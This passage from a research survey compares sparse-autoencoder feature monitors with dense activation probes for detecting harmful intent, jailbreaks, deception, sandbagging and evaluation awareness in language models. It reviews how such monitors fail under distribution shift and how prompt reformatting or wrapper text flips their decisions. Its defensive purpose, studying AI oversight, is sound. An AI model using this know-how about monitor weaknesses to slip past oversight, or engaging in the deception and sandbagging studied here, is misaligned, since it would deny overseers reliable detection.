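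A trained feature can also match the labels for the wrong reason. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single feature on each of their tasks and had a language model describe it. The best feature for the "living room" task responded to mentions of living rooms and had an AUROC of 0.999. But one feature, described as responding to mathematical or programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, and the researchers concluded that it was tracking text length. Another feature responded mainly to punctuation, yet it separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. A monitor using either feature alone would be accurate on the test data but perform poorly elsewhere.

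### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled training data

In theory, a few-feature monitor can need about 25 times fewer labelled examples than a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether few-feature monitors do better when training data is scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

In their "quiver of arrows" test, the researchers checked whether few-feature monitors would help an operator who can train several kinds of monitor and keep the one that does best on validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for this purpose. They first chose among five methods that read raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They then added few-feature monitors with k = 16 and k = 128 to the options and checked whether the chosen monitor did better on separate test data. Choosing by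 test score would have given the added monitors an unfair advantage, because the best of many scores is partly luck.

With plentiful, balanced training data, a monitor that used only a few features scored highest on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test AUROC fell slightly when these monitors were among the options, which can happen when a monitor scores highest on validation data by luck.

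The researchers then varied the training set size from 2 to 1,024 examples and, separately, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Adding few-feature monitors gave no meaningful average improvement in any setting. These monitors won on up to 40 tasks in some settings, but that figure is misleading for the smallest training sets, because several methods often had perfect validation scores there and the researchers broke ties in favour of features.

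In the experiment on mislabelled data, up to half of the training labels were flipped at random. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong, so the experiment directly compared a monitor using k = 128 features with logistic regression on raw activations. The few-feature monitor did worse on average. Tests on Llama-3.1-8B also found no advantage to using features when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

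The predicted saving in labelled data therefore did not appear, probably because a penalty on large weights lets a dense probe find a good direction from far fewer examples than it has weights. Adding examples of the more common class can also help when data is scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of monitor on 1 to 10 spam emails. Including 1,750 ordinary emails in the training data, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised the AUROC of the five best monitors by an average of 0.045.

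One experiment did favour a very small monitor. CoLA is a dataset of sentences that people labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature often responded to clearly ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with the original label on 25%. Against the corrected labels, a monitor using only that feature was about as accurate overall as one with k = 128 and as logistic regression on raw activations. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst.

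Unlike random flips, the errors in CoLA probably follow a pattern, which a monitor with thousands of weights can learn but a monitor with one weight mostly cannot. But if the single feature did better on mislabelled sentences and about equally well overall, it must have done worse on correctly labelled ones.

### Removing features that look irrelevant

Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the inputs of eight tasks after training, for example by translating prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on raw activations generally performed better on the changed inputs than the few-feature monitors did, possibly because the monitors included irrelevant features that had matched the training labels by chance. If so, removing those features should improve the monitors' performance.

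The researchers tested this on three tasks where monitors with few features did badly. They took the top 8 features for each task and had one language model describe them. A second model, OpenAI's o1, ranked the features by relevance, giving lower ranks to those likely to fail on the changed inputs. The researchers then rebuilt each monitor with fewer and fewer features, down to the most relevant one.

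Pruning from eight features to one raised AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task, where the changed inputs were in French, and by 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, identifying politicians, the paper's text describes AUROC as increasing by 0.077 after pruning but then concludes that the task needs all eight features. The figure caption and the appendix both describe pruning as failing on this task, so the change was almost certainly a decrease of 0.077. If so, the two gains total 0.076 and almost exactly offset the loss.

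Even where pruning helped, the improvement was much smaller than the drop caused by the changed inputs. In the living-room task, the most relevant feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on French ones. Pruning cannot fix this drop, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The relevance ranking was also imperfect. The feature that o1 ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had a slightly higher AUROC on the French prompts than the living-room feature.

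### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

Tillman and Mossing recommend few-feature monitors over dense probes when running the model a second time is impractical. Kantamneni and colleagues found almost no tasks where features helped. The main difference between the studies may be how the monitors combined tokens.

Tillman and Mossing took each feature's maximum over the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token in their main tests. This choice of pooling can matter more than k. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a 20-feature monitor for Gemma-2-9B was 79.8% accurate when it averaged over tokens and 69.1% accurate when it read only the last one. Raising k from 20 to 100 improved accuracy by less than half that difference.

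Taking the maximum works well for features because a feature is usually zero on unrelated tokens, so its maximum shows whether the concept appeared anywhere in the text. A single number in a raw activation has no such meaning, and taking each number's maximum separately mixes values from unrelated tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling helped few-feature monitors and hurt dense probes. Comparisons that max-pool both, such as Anthropic's study of feature classifiers, therefore put the dense probe at a disadvantage.

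Attention pooling gives the dense probe a suitable way to read the whole text. The probe learns two lists of d weights, q and v, and computes

z = Σ_t a_t (v·x_t), where a_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_s exp(q·x_s)

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The weights q determine how much each token counts, and v scores its content. This probe has only twice as many weights as an ordinary dense probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention-pooled probe to test whether the apparent advantage of features was really an advantage of pooling. With k = 128, last-token feature monitors beat the methods that read raw activations on 2.2% of tasks. Max-pooling the features raised this to 19.6%, and adding the attention-pooled probe to the competing methods lowered it to 8.7%. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 tasks in the paper's results table, although the paper describes a sample of 60.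 The attention-pooled probe eliminated five of the nine wins, which suggests that pooling explains some of the advantage, but five tasks is a small number.

Pooling across tokens helps on some tasks but not others. In detecting hate speech, a last-token dense probe had an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.788 for the best pooled feature monitor and 0.812 for the attention-pooled probe. A few words anywhere in a message can make it hateful, so reading every token is useful. In recognising when one sentence neither follows from another nor contradicts it, the last-token dense probe had the highest AUROC at 0.856, compared with 0.742 for the best pooled feature monitor and 0.844 for the attention-pooled probe. That judgement depends on both sentences together, and the model probably finishes computing it only near the end of the text.

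Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention-pooled probe, so pooling could account for much of the advantage they found. Two other results support this explanation. First, their monitors worked equally well without the cutoff that sets weak features to zero, so the gain did not come from sparse feature values. Second, when the researchers added a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, a last-token dense probe with enough training data performed about as well as the feature monitors. The question probably leads the model to gather the relevant information at the final token. With little training data, this method did better than the feature monitors, though it requires running the model again on the passage and question.

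On the sentiment task, max-pooled features did worse than last-token dense probes when there was little training data. This fits earlier research, which suggests that models summarise sentiment at the end of a review. That would leave little to gain from reading other tokens.

Pooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the studies differ in several other ways. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of 42 because raw-activation methods did best there, which may have favoured those methods. Tillman and Mossing used a layer three quarters of the way through the model and a much better-matched dictionary, which they trained on 136 billion tokens and then adapted using 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Task difficulty also matters, because the last-token dense probe already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in 21 of the 46 tasks in the pooling comparison, which left almost no room for features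 to do better.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions against attributing the conflicting results to pooling alone. It recommends a study that varies the pooling and feature selection while keeping the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same. Such a study would also need to vary the number of features, k. Kantamneni and colleagues compared pooled features with attention-pooled probes only at k = 128, and Tillman and Mossing varied the number of pooled features but did not include an attention-pooled probe. Neither study shows how a pooled monitor with 10 features compares with the strongest dense probe.

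## Tests on data unlike the training data

Few-feature monitors usually do slightly worse than dense probes on texts like those they trained on. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the inputs of eight tasks to test distribution shift, and found that few-feature monitors generally did worse there too. Many researchers had expected them to do better under shift, which could have made them the better choice overall. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind ran a more detailed test on a safety task, detecting prompts from users who want something harmful.

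### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They took harmful training prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks to harmful prompts, which can make the prompts look less harmful. They also created harmless prompts that look harmful by placing a harmful request inside an innocent task, such as counting the request's words. A monitor that only detects dangerous words would misclassify these harmless prompts.

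The shifted test set drew on new sources: AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that sound toxic but are harmless, and an internal chat dataset. Training included four jailbreaks, and the shifted test used two others. The innocent tasks in training were counting words or ignoring one item in a list, while those in the shifted test were repeating the text in capitals or finding synonyms. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 shifted examples.

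The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. However, the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold could still have changed, because AUROC does not measure it.

One-feature monitors did poorly even on the training data, because no single feature separated the examples well. Smith and colleagues then tried monitors with 2 to 50 features. On data like the training data, about five features closed most of the gap to the dense probe, although the researchers put the number at about 20 in their summary. The gap remained wider on data unlike the training data, but they had predicted the opposite for a good dictionary.

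The dictionary also mattered, since the original one had learned its features from general text rather than conversations. Further training on chats improved the monitors but closed only about half the gap. The dense probe scored 0.999, so this test could show whether features matched it but not whether they were better.

### Why the features did worse

A small k does not fully explain the result. Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the activations that the autoencoder rebuilt from its features. This probe uses every feature in the dictionary, but it still scored lower than a dense probe on the original activations, by the amount shown in the table.

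| Dictionary | Training data | Familiar test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar data but 16 to 27 times larger on data unlike the training data. A plausible reason is that many signals separate the familiar classes, so a monitor can work without some of them. Fewer of those signals work on new data, and the rebuilt activation may lack one that does.

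Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a small monitor. The dictionary may represent the right concepts but blur them, or it may lack some of them. Accidental patterns may also have features as clear as those for the right concepts.

The researchers suspect a mixture of these causes. The loss in the rebuilt activations suggests that the dictionary is missing something useful. Better autoencoders could fix blurred or missing concepts, but they would not make harmful intent simpler. A person could remove features that represent accidental patterns, and the researchers had already done something similar.

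The researchers removed question marks, closing brackets and other formatting differences between the classes, which features had revealed, from the data before the final experiments. This also helped the dense probe, which would otherwise presumably have learned the same patterns and done worse under shift. The comparison therefore understates the value of human-readable features. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar patterns by looking at the texts on which a dense probe scored highest, so cleaning the data may not require features.

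Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than testing the dictionary itself. He argued that this could be false even with a perfect dictionary, and thought it fairer to let people choose or exclude features by their meaning. One author replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. The results from the rebuilt activations support this reply, because a perfect dictionary would not lose useful information. But Marks's objection still applies to the selection step, which used only labels.

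In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the dictionary itself by replacing 30% of the words or word fragments in the training text with "...". This breaks up words that usually occur together, which should reduce feature absorption. On the eight tasks with changed inputs from Kantamneni and colleagues, the average AUROC of monitors that read features rose by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B. Dense probes on the original activations still scored higher. The dictionaries had only 4,096 features, so larger ones might benefit more or less.

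### Good features that training does not find

A dictionary can contain a feature that works on new data even when the training labels don't identify that feature. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, which tested whether monitors could recognise questions that a model can answer. They trained the monitors on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. Their dictionaries for Gemma 2 had about 131,000 features, and each monitor read one feature at the last token.

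On new SQuAD questions, the best features had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for dense probes. The researchers then tested the monitors on four other datasets. One contained equations in which a variable might have no stated value, and another contained questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people.

Neither the features nor the dense probe transferred consistently. Several features and the dense probe did well on the equations. On a dataset similar to SQuAD, a few features matched the dense probe. Features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. On the celebrity questions, a few features did considerably better than the dense probe, which did poorly. However, trying several features on each new dataset gives them more chances to succeed than a single dense probe has. An operator without labels for the new data would not know which feature to use.

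Heindrich and colleagues searched the dictionary directly on the new datasets and found good features for the equations, celebrities and yes-or-no questions in an earlier layer, but training on SQuAD had not selected them. Combining more features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature. They conclude that the usual selection method can fail even when suitable features exist. Results may also depend on the type of shift in the data, since features generalised well in some settings of Anthropic's test on translated prompts.

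### Choosing directions by what they mean

If the right directions exist, a better rule for selecting them should produce monitors that are both small and reliable under shift. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this idea in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using principal components instead of sparse-autoencoder features. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training data. The researchers kept the 100 components along which the training activations vary most and asked which of them a deception monitor should use.

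The training data for every monitor came from role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an opportunity to lie. Removing ambiguous responses left 172 deceptive examples and 59 honest ones. The tests used three other situations. In two, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information, and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, called sandbagging, the model deliberately performs badly on some tasks.

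A dense probe trained on the role-playing data had an AUROC of 0.706 on the trading reports, 0.874 on the direct question and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on labelled examples of each situation scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only the 100 components. The components therefore contained the information, but training on role-playing had not produced the right combination.

Yoo and Skapars then ran a greedy search, which starts with no components, tries each of the 100 and keeps the one that most improves AUROC on the new situation. It repeats this until no addition improves AUROC by more than 0.001. The weight on each component still comes from the role-playing data, but the search uses labels from the new situation to choose which components the monitor can use. They held out a fifth of the new data at a time to avoid testing on the same examples that guided the search.

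The search selected an average of 15 components for the trading reports, 8 for the direct question and 14 for sandbagging. AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained directly on those situations. These results show what is possible, but such monitors would be hard to build in practice because they need labelled examples of the shift.

The researchers tested whether small size alone explained the improvement by building monitors from the same number of components, chosen in order of variance. These monitors did much worse on the trading reports and sandbagging. Monitors built from the components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily did about as well as those using the full activation. Choosing the components that best separated the new situation's classes improved results on the trading reports but did worse than guessing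 on sandbagging.

AUROC changes greatly across these comparisons even though the number of components is fixed, so the choice of directions matters more than their number, at least in this range. Leaving out directions that separate the role-playing examples for accidental reasons can help, because training can no longer give them weight. But leaving out the wrong directions removes the useful signal and keeps the accidental one.

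The next experiment is close to the test Marks had proposed, but with a language model in place of a person. For each component, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It rated no component above 6. The researchers kept the 19 components it rated 6 in each of two runs, without using any data from the new situations.

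One of these components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and another tracked hedged, defensive wording. The table compares the AUROC of a monitor using the 19 components with the AUROCs for the full activation and the greedy search.

| Situation | Full activation | 19 components chosen by description | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
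| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing components by description recovered 78% of the greedy search's improvement on the trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. On the direct question, most methods did about equally well because the dense probe was already good. The 19 components also beat the other 81 in all three situations, so their descriptions were useful, but they were an imperfect guide. GPT-5-mini gave only a 3 to a component that mostly contrasted medical leave with project updates, but the greedy search chose it for two of the three situations.

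This is encouraging evidence for small monitors, but most of it comes from one successful transfer. The trading reports include only 61 deceptive examples, which gives the AUROC of 0.881 a margin of error of roughly 0.06. The improvement of 0.175 is much larger than that, so it is probably real. The comparison doesn't include a monitor with 19 components picked at random, which would show more clearly how much the descriptions helped.

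All the results come from one model, one layer and one training dataset. They don't show whether the same components would work after training on different lies, whether descriptions would be as useful in another model, or whether sparse-autoencoder features would work as well as principal components. The greedy searches for the two trading situations selected no components in common, so there may be no single small set that works for all deception. But different sets can work equally well and a greedy search finds only one, so the searches could have missed a shared set.

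### Can one probe cover all deception?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) compared a general deception probe with probes for specific kinds of deception. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to be honest or deceptive, then gave it the same opening of a factual statement in both cases. They trained a dense probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true.

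One study varied the instructions to target 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested more general wordings. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7%. The study tested the probes on ten datasets of responses the model wrote itself.

The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best general-purpose probe, chosen using a small validation set, averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108, but the researchers picked those probes by their scores on the test data, so some of that gain is luck.

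Two checks suggest that much of the gain is real. The specialised probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also created a dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 datasets, but it was among the three best probes on only eight. An operator who knows what kind of deception to expect can therefore often improve on the standard probe by using the matching one, but not always.

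Even the specialised probes were far from the best possible, since probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should use probes that match their particular concerns instead of looking for a universal detector.

Their results do not rule out a universal detector, because they did not train any probe on a mixture of the test situations. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried such a mixture with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of true or false statement, such as those about facts, logic or fiction, generally worked on the others. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the user expected false statements. A single dense probe trained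 on all the situations did well on each, roughly matching the best specialised probe.

Ying and colleagues also measured why some probes transfer and others do not. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, they computed

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how their numbers vary together. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine similarity between their weights explained only 56%. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, although the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions. The measure requires a probe trained on the new situation, so it can explain a failure but cannot warn an operator who has no labels for that situation.

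In another experiment, the researchers found four directions that distinguished truth from falsehood in every situation they had trained on, then removed these directions from the activations. New probes could still accurately classify the kind of statement they were trained on, but their accuracy on other kinds fell towards chance. Activations therefore contain both general and specialised signals, and training data from one situation is not enough to tell them apart.

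Probes can remain reliable under distribution shift when the training data contains no shortcuts. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by irrelevant text. They asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. Because they paired the words at random in every example, neither the noun nor the position of an action could reveal the answer. They trained a dense probe to read the correct action from the activation and treated disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a sign of error.

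The researchers then froze the probe and tested it with new words, new kinds of irrelevant text and different amounts of it. Before these changes, the probe's AUROC was on average about 0.12 higher than that of the model's own confidence. When they made one change at a time, the advantage averaged 0.10 and was positive in all six models every time. When they combined two changes, the average advantage fell to about 0.07, and in one model the probe did worse than the model's confidence.

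This is good evidence that probes do not always fail under shift, but it comes from an artificial task with one-word answers. In real safety datasets, the labels usually correlate with other properties besides the one of interest. The figures also measure the monitor's advantage over the model's confidence, not the drop in the monitor's own AUROC.

### Accidental patterns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that a monitor can fail badly if it learns the differences between two datasets instead of harmfulness. They trained classifiers on a model's final-layer activations at the last token, using Alpaca for harmless prompts and one of two collections for harmful ones. Accuracy was above 98% on data like the training data. In one test on Gemma-3-27B, the classifier flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset, but only 1.2% of the harmful requests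 in AdvBench and none of those in HarmBench, so flagging prompts at random at a 10% rate would have caught more harmful requests.

A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was almost as accurate on the familiar data. High accuracy on these datasets therefore does not require understanding harm, though the activation monitor may not have used the same cues.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the harmful content in prompts while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers rephrased the prompts without changing their meaning, the false-positive rate on two of the datasets fell to between 0% and 17%. The original structure had therefore caused most of the false alarms. Alarming words also seemed to trigger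 the classifiers. On another set of harmless prompts containing such words, including a question about killing a computer process, false-positive rates were 40% to 80%.

These results differ sharply from the near-perfect transfer that Smith and colleagues found, even though both studies used Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench. Smith and colleagues removed obvious formatting differences, trained on harmless prompts that contained harmful text, and read a middle layer instead of the last one. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but better training examples probably account for much of the gap.

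A study of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, supports this explanation. Researchers often look for this ability by training probes to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and a dense probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5% of them as tests. The same probe classified none of a set of conversational test questions as tests, so it had apparently learned to recognise the format.

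Devbunova then trained a probe on both formats for both classes, so that format no longer predicted the label. The false-positive rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe detected all the conversational test questions. However, the new training data came from the same four datasets as the test data, so the result shows that training can remove a known shortcut but doesn't show whether the probe would work on a fifth dataset.

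Accidental patterns can also cause false alarms in deception monitors. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human-like motives to AI models, tested existing deception probes on honest text that resembled deception. The probes often flagged sarcasm and recitation, so they may respond to false statements whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

All the monitors in these tests read whole activations. A monitor that reads only a few features could fail in the same way if just one of those features responded to multiple-choice formatting.

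### Training data that covers the right cases

Operators often have to train monitors on artificial examples because real cases are rare. Some use off-policy data, meaning responses that the monitored model did not write. Natarajan and colleagues trained on scripted statements and tested on the model's own responses, which may explain part of the gap between their probes and those trained on the test datasets.

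Responses can also be artificial because researchers told the model how to behave. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was instructed to tell with lies it told because the situation gave it an incentive. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

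The gap was much larger when the classifier had to distinguish invented information from omissions and honest answers. After training on instructed examples, it correctly identified 99.5% of spontaneous honest answers but only 16% of inventions and 39% of omissions. A monitor trained on instructed lies may look reliable on honest text but miss most spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it can also detect the more obvious instructed kind. But the study covers only one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous examples.

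The amount and variety of training data a monitor needs depend on the property it detects. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tested monitors for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the monitors read activations from Gemma-3-27B. For each monitor, Checkervarty estimated how many training examples it needed to achieve half its eventual improvement in AUROC.

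The monitors needed a median of 22 training examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following. When the training examples matched the kind of conversation in the test, they needed only about 7 for the first two properties and 11 for instruction following, so the gap was not because each kind of instruction failure was much harder to learn.

The difference came mostly from how well monitors trained on one kind of conversation worked on another. Checkervarty trained monitors on one kind and tested them on the others. The median results were as follows.

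| Property | AUROC on other kinds, artificial data | AUROC on other kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Training a monitor on examples of unjustified refusals may do little to help it detect replies that contradict a document. Adding a few examples of such contradictions might fix this, but adding more refusals would not. For detecting high-stakes situations, training on one kind of conversation gives the monitor most of what it needs for other kinds.

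An operator can run the same test before deployment by dividing the training data into kinds and checking how well a monitor trained on each kind transfers to the others. This does not require data from real users, but it can only reveal gaps between kinds that the operator has thought to include. AUROC values were higher for artificial data than for real data, so the test may make a monitor look more robust than it is. Variation in length is easy to overlook, and Kramár and colleagues report that probes struggle with long contexts. Checkervarty tested only monitors that read the whole activation, so it is unclear whether a monitor that reads only a few features would need the same variety of examples.

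## Whether the chosen features keep responding

A monitor can also fail on content that it used to catch. A user might put the same harmful request in a new format, or a developer might retrain the sparse autoencoder or fine-tune the model. Each of these changes can affect which features respond to the request, even though its meaning stays the same. A monitor that reads fewer features depends more on each of them.

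### How one feature can change a decision

A few-feature monitor adds up weighted feature values, so any change in its score splits exactly into one term per feature:

z(x′) − z(x) = Σ w_f δ_f

Here x and x′ are the activations for the original and changed texts, w_f is the monitor's weight on feature f, and δ_f is the change in that feature's value.

Suppose a monitor reads three features with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, adds a constant of −1.5 and flags any text that scores above zero. On a harmful request, the features have values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, so the score is

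2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.5 = 1.5

The margin is therefore 1.5. If a new format lowers the first feature to 0.2, its term in the sum is 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6. The score drops to −0.1 and the monitor misses the request, even though the other two features respond as strongly as before.

Spreading the weight over more features limits this damage. Suppose a monitor has 15 features, each with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1.0 on the same request. With the same constant, the score is again 1.5, but a feature that falls to 0.2 lowers it by only 0.16. At least ten features have to fall this far at once before the monitor misses the request. If each feature has an independent 10% chance of losing 80% of its value, the monitor misses about two requests in ten million. The three-feature monitor misses 10% of requests, because it fails whenever its first feature falls this far.

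The larger monitor loses its advantage if its features fail together. A format that lowers all 15 features to 0.2 reduces the score by 2.4, to −0.9. If 10% of requests use such a format, the larger monitor also misses 10% of requests.

Real features probably fall between these extremes. Suppose k features contribute equally and the changes in any two of them have correlation ρ. Compared with a monitor that puts all its weight on one feature, the typical change in score is smaller by a factor of

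√(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

With 15 features, this factor is 0.26 when the correlation ρ is 0 and 0.59 when ρ is 0.3. When ρ is 0.3, adding more features cannot bring it below about 0.55. Some correlation is likely in practice, because features that separate the same two classes often respond to overlapping concepts.

### Reformatted prompts

Mei and Ma (2026, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*) measured how much features change when a prompt's wording or surroundings change but its content does not. They used 1,000 short prompts and 27 public autoencoders for eight language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the six kinds of change added text around the prompt, such as an unrelated sentence or the label "Prompt:". The other two made local edits, inserting punctuation or swapping a minor word, such as a person's name. Every version kept one phrase intact, and they read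 the features at the end of that phrase.

The table shows the share of originally active features that became inactive. It also shows the average change in the features that changed most consistently, scaled so that the six kinds of change average 1.

| Change to the prompt | Features that became inactive | Relative size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | 47% | 1.47 |
| Distracting instruction | 49% | 1.34 |
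| Instruction about how to respond | 45% | 1.20 |
| Format label or wrapper | 48% | 1.16 |
| Extra punctuation | 19% | 0.53 |
| Swapped word | 13% | 0.31 |

Added text had about three times the effect of local edits on average, and a larger effect in all 27 autoencoders. This is not necessarily a fault in the features, because an activation also carries information about earlier text. When the researchers stopped Pythia-70M from attending to the added sentences, over 90% of the change disappeared. But a monitor trained on bare requests will still receive a different set of active features when the same request appears inside a template.

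To find out how this affects decisions, Mei and Ma trained two classifiers to detect harmful prompts, then froze them. Training started with the whole dictionary and discarded features mainly through an L1 penalty. The classifier for Gemma 3 4B kept 415 features and the one for Llama 3.1 8B kept 862. Even on unaltered prompts, they missed 23.3% and 33.3% of the harmful ones, with false-positive rates of 7.3% and 6.0%.

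Between 4.2% and 9.5% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and the kind of change. AUROC barely reflected these flips, staying above 0.90 throughout. Some flips were false alarms rather than misses. In Gemma, compared with local edits, added text reduced the margin more for harmless prompts and less for harmful ones, as would happen if scores rose in general.

Larger feature changes did not reliably cause more flips. In Llama, extra punctuation flipped 7.1% of decisions and format wrappers flipped 6.9%, although punctuation changed the features only about half as much. This follows from the decomposition, because a large δ_f has no effect if the classifier gives that feature no weight, and terms with opposite signs cancel.

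The original margin was much more informative. Among prompts the classifiers initially classified correctly, it predicted which ones they would repeatedly misclassify after a change, with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Subtracting the average loss of margin over five altered versions raised both AUROCs to about 0.96 on ten other versions. An operator could therefore send cases near the threshold to a second classifier, as a cascade does.

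Mei and Ma also asked how many features account for the change in score. For each prompt and kind of change, they picked up to 20 features that had changed strongly and consistently across five altered versions. They then summed the absolute values of all the terms w_f δ_f on ten other versions. The selected features made up 43.0% of the total in Gemma and 56.2% in Llama. Picking features by their effect on the score, rather than by how much they changed, raised the shares to 94% and 92%.

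A classifier with hundreds of features can therefore depend on about 20 of them for any one decision, partly because these dictionaries have only about 50 to 60 active features per token. The number of weights thus overstates how well a monitor is protected against the failure of a few features. A developer cannot fix this by deleting 20 unreliable features, because the 20 differ from prompt to prompt. Restoring the strongly changing features to their original values corrected about 72% of the errors in each model, but an operator who receives only the reformatted prompt does not know those values.

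Training on altered prompts is a more practical remedy, though the evidence on which prompts to use is mixed. When Mei and Ma favoured prompts with the largest feature changes instead of selecting them at random, the average miss rate across five runs fell from 20.5% to 17.7% in Gemma, but only from 24.4% to 23.6% in Llama. AUROC did not consistently improve.

The study does not include a dense probe, so it cannot show whether features are less stable than raw activations. It also reads features at only one token. A monitor that takes each feature's maximum over the text could still catch a feature that responds elsewhere.

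### Features that miss matching texts

People who inspect a monitor usually look at texts that activate each feature, so they don't see the texts that the feature misses. Every example they see for a feature might be a harmful request, even if the feature responds to only half of such requests.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features respond to new texts similar to those that activated them before. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 short texts that activated it and asked for ten more of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it. This method does not need a written description of the feature, which might be wrong.

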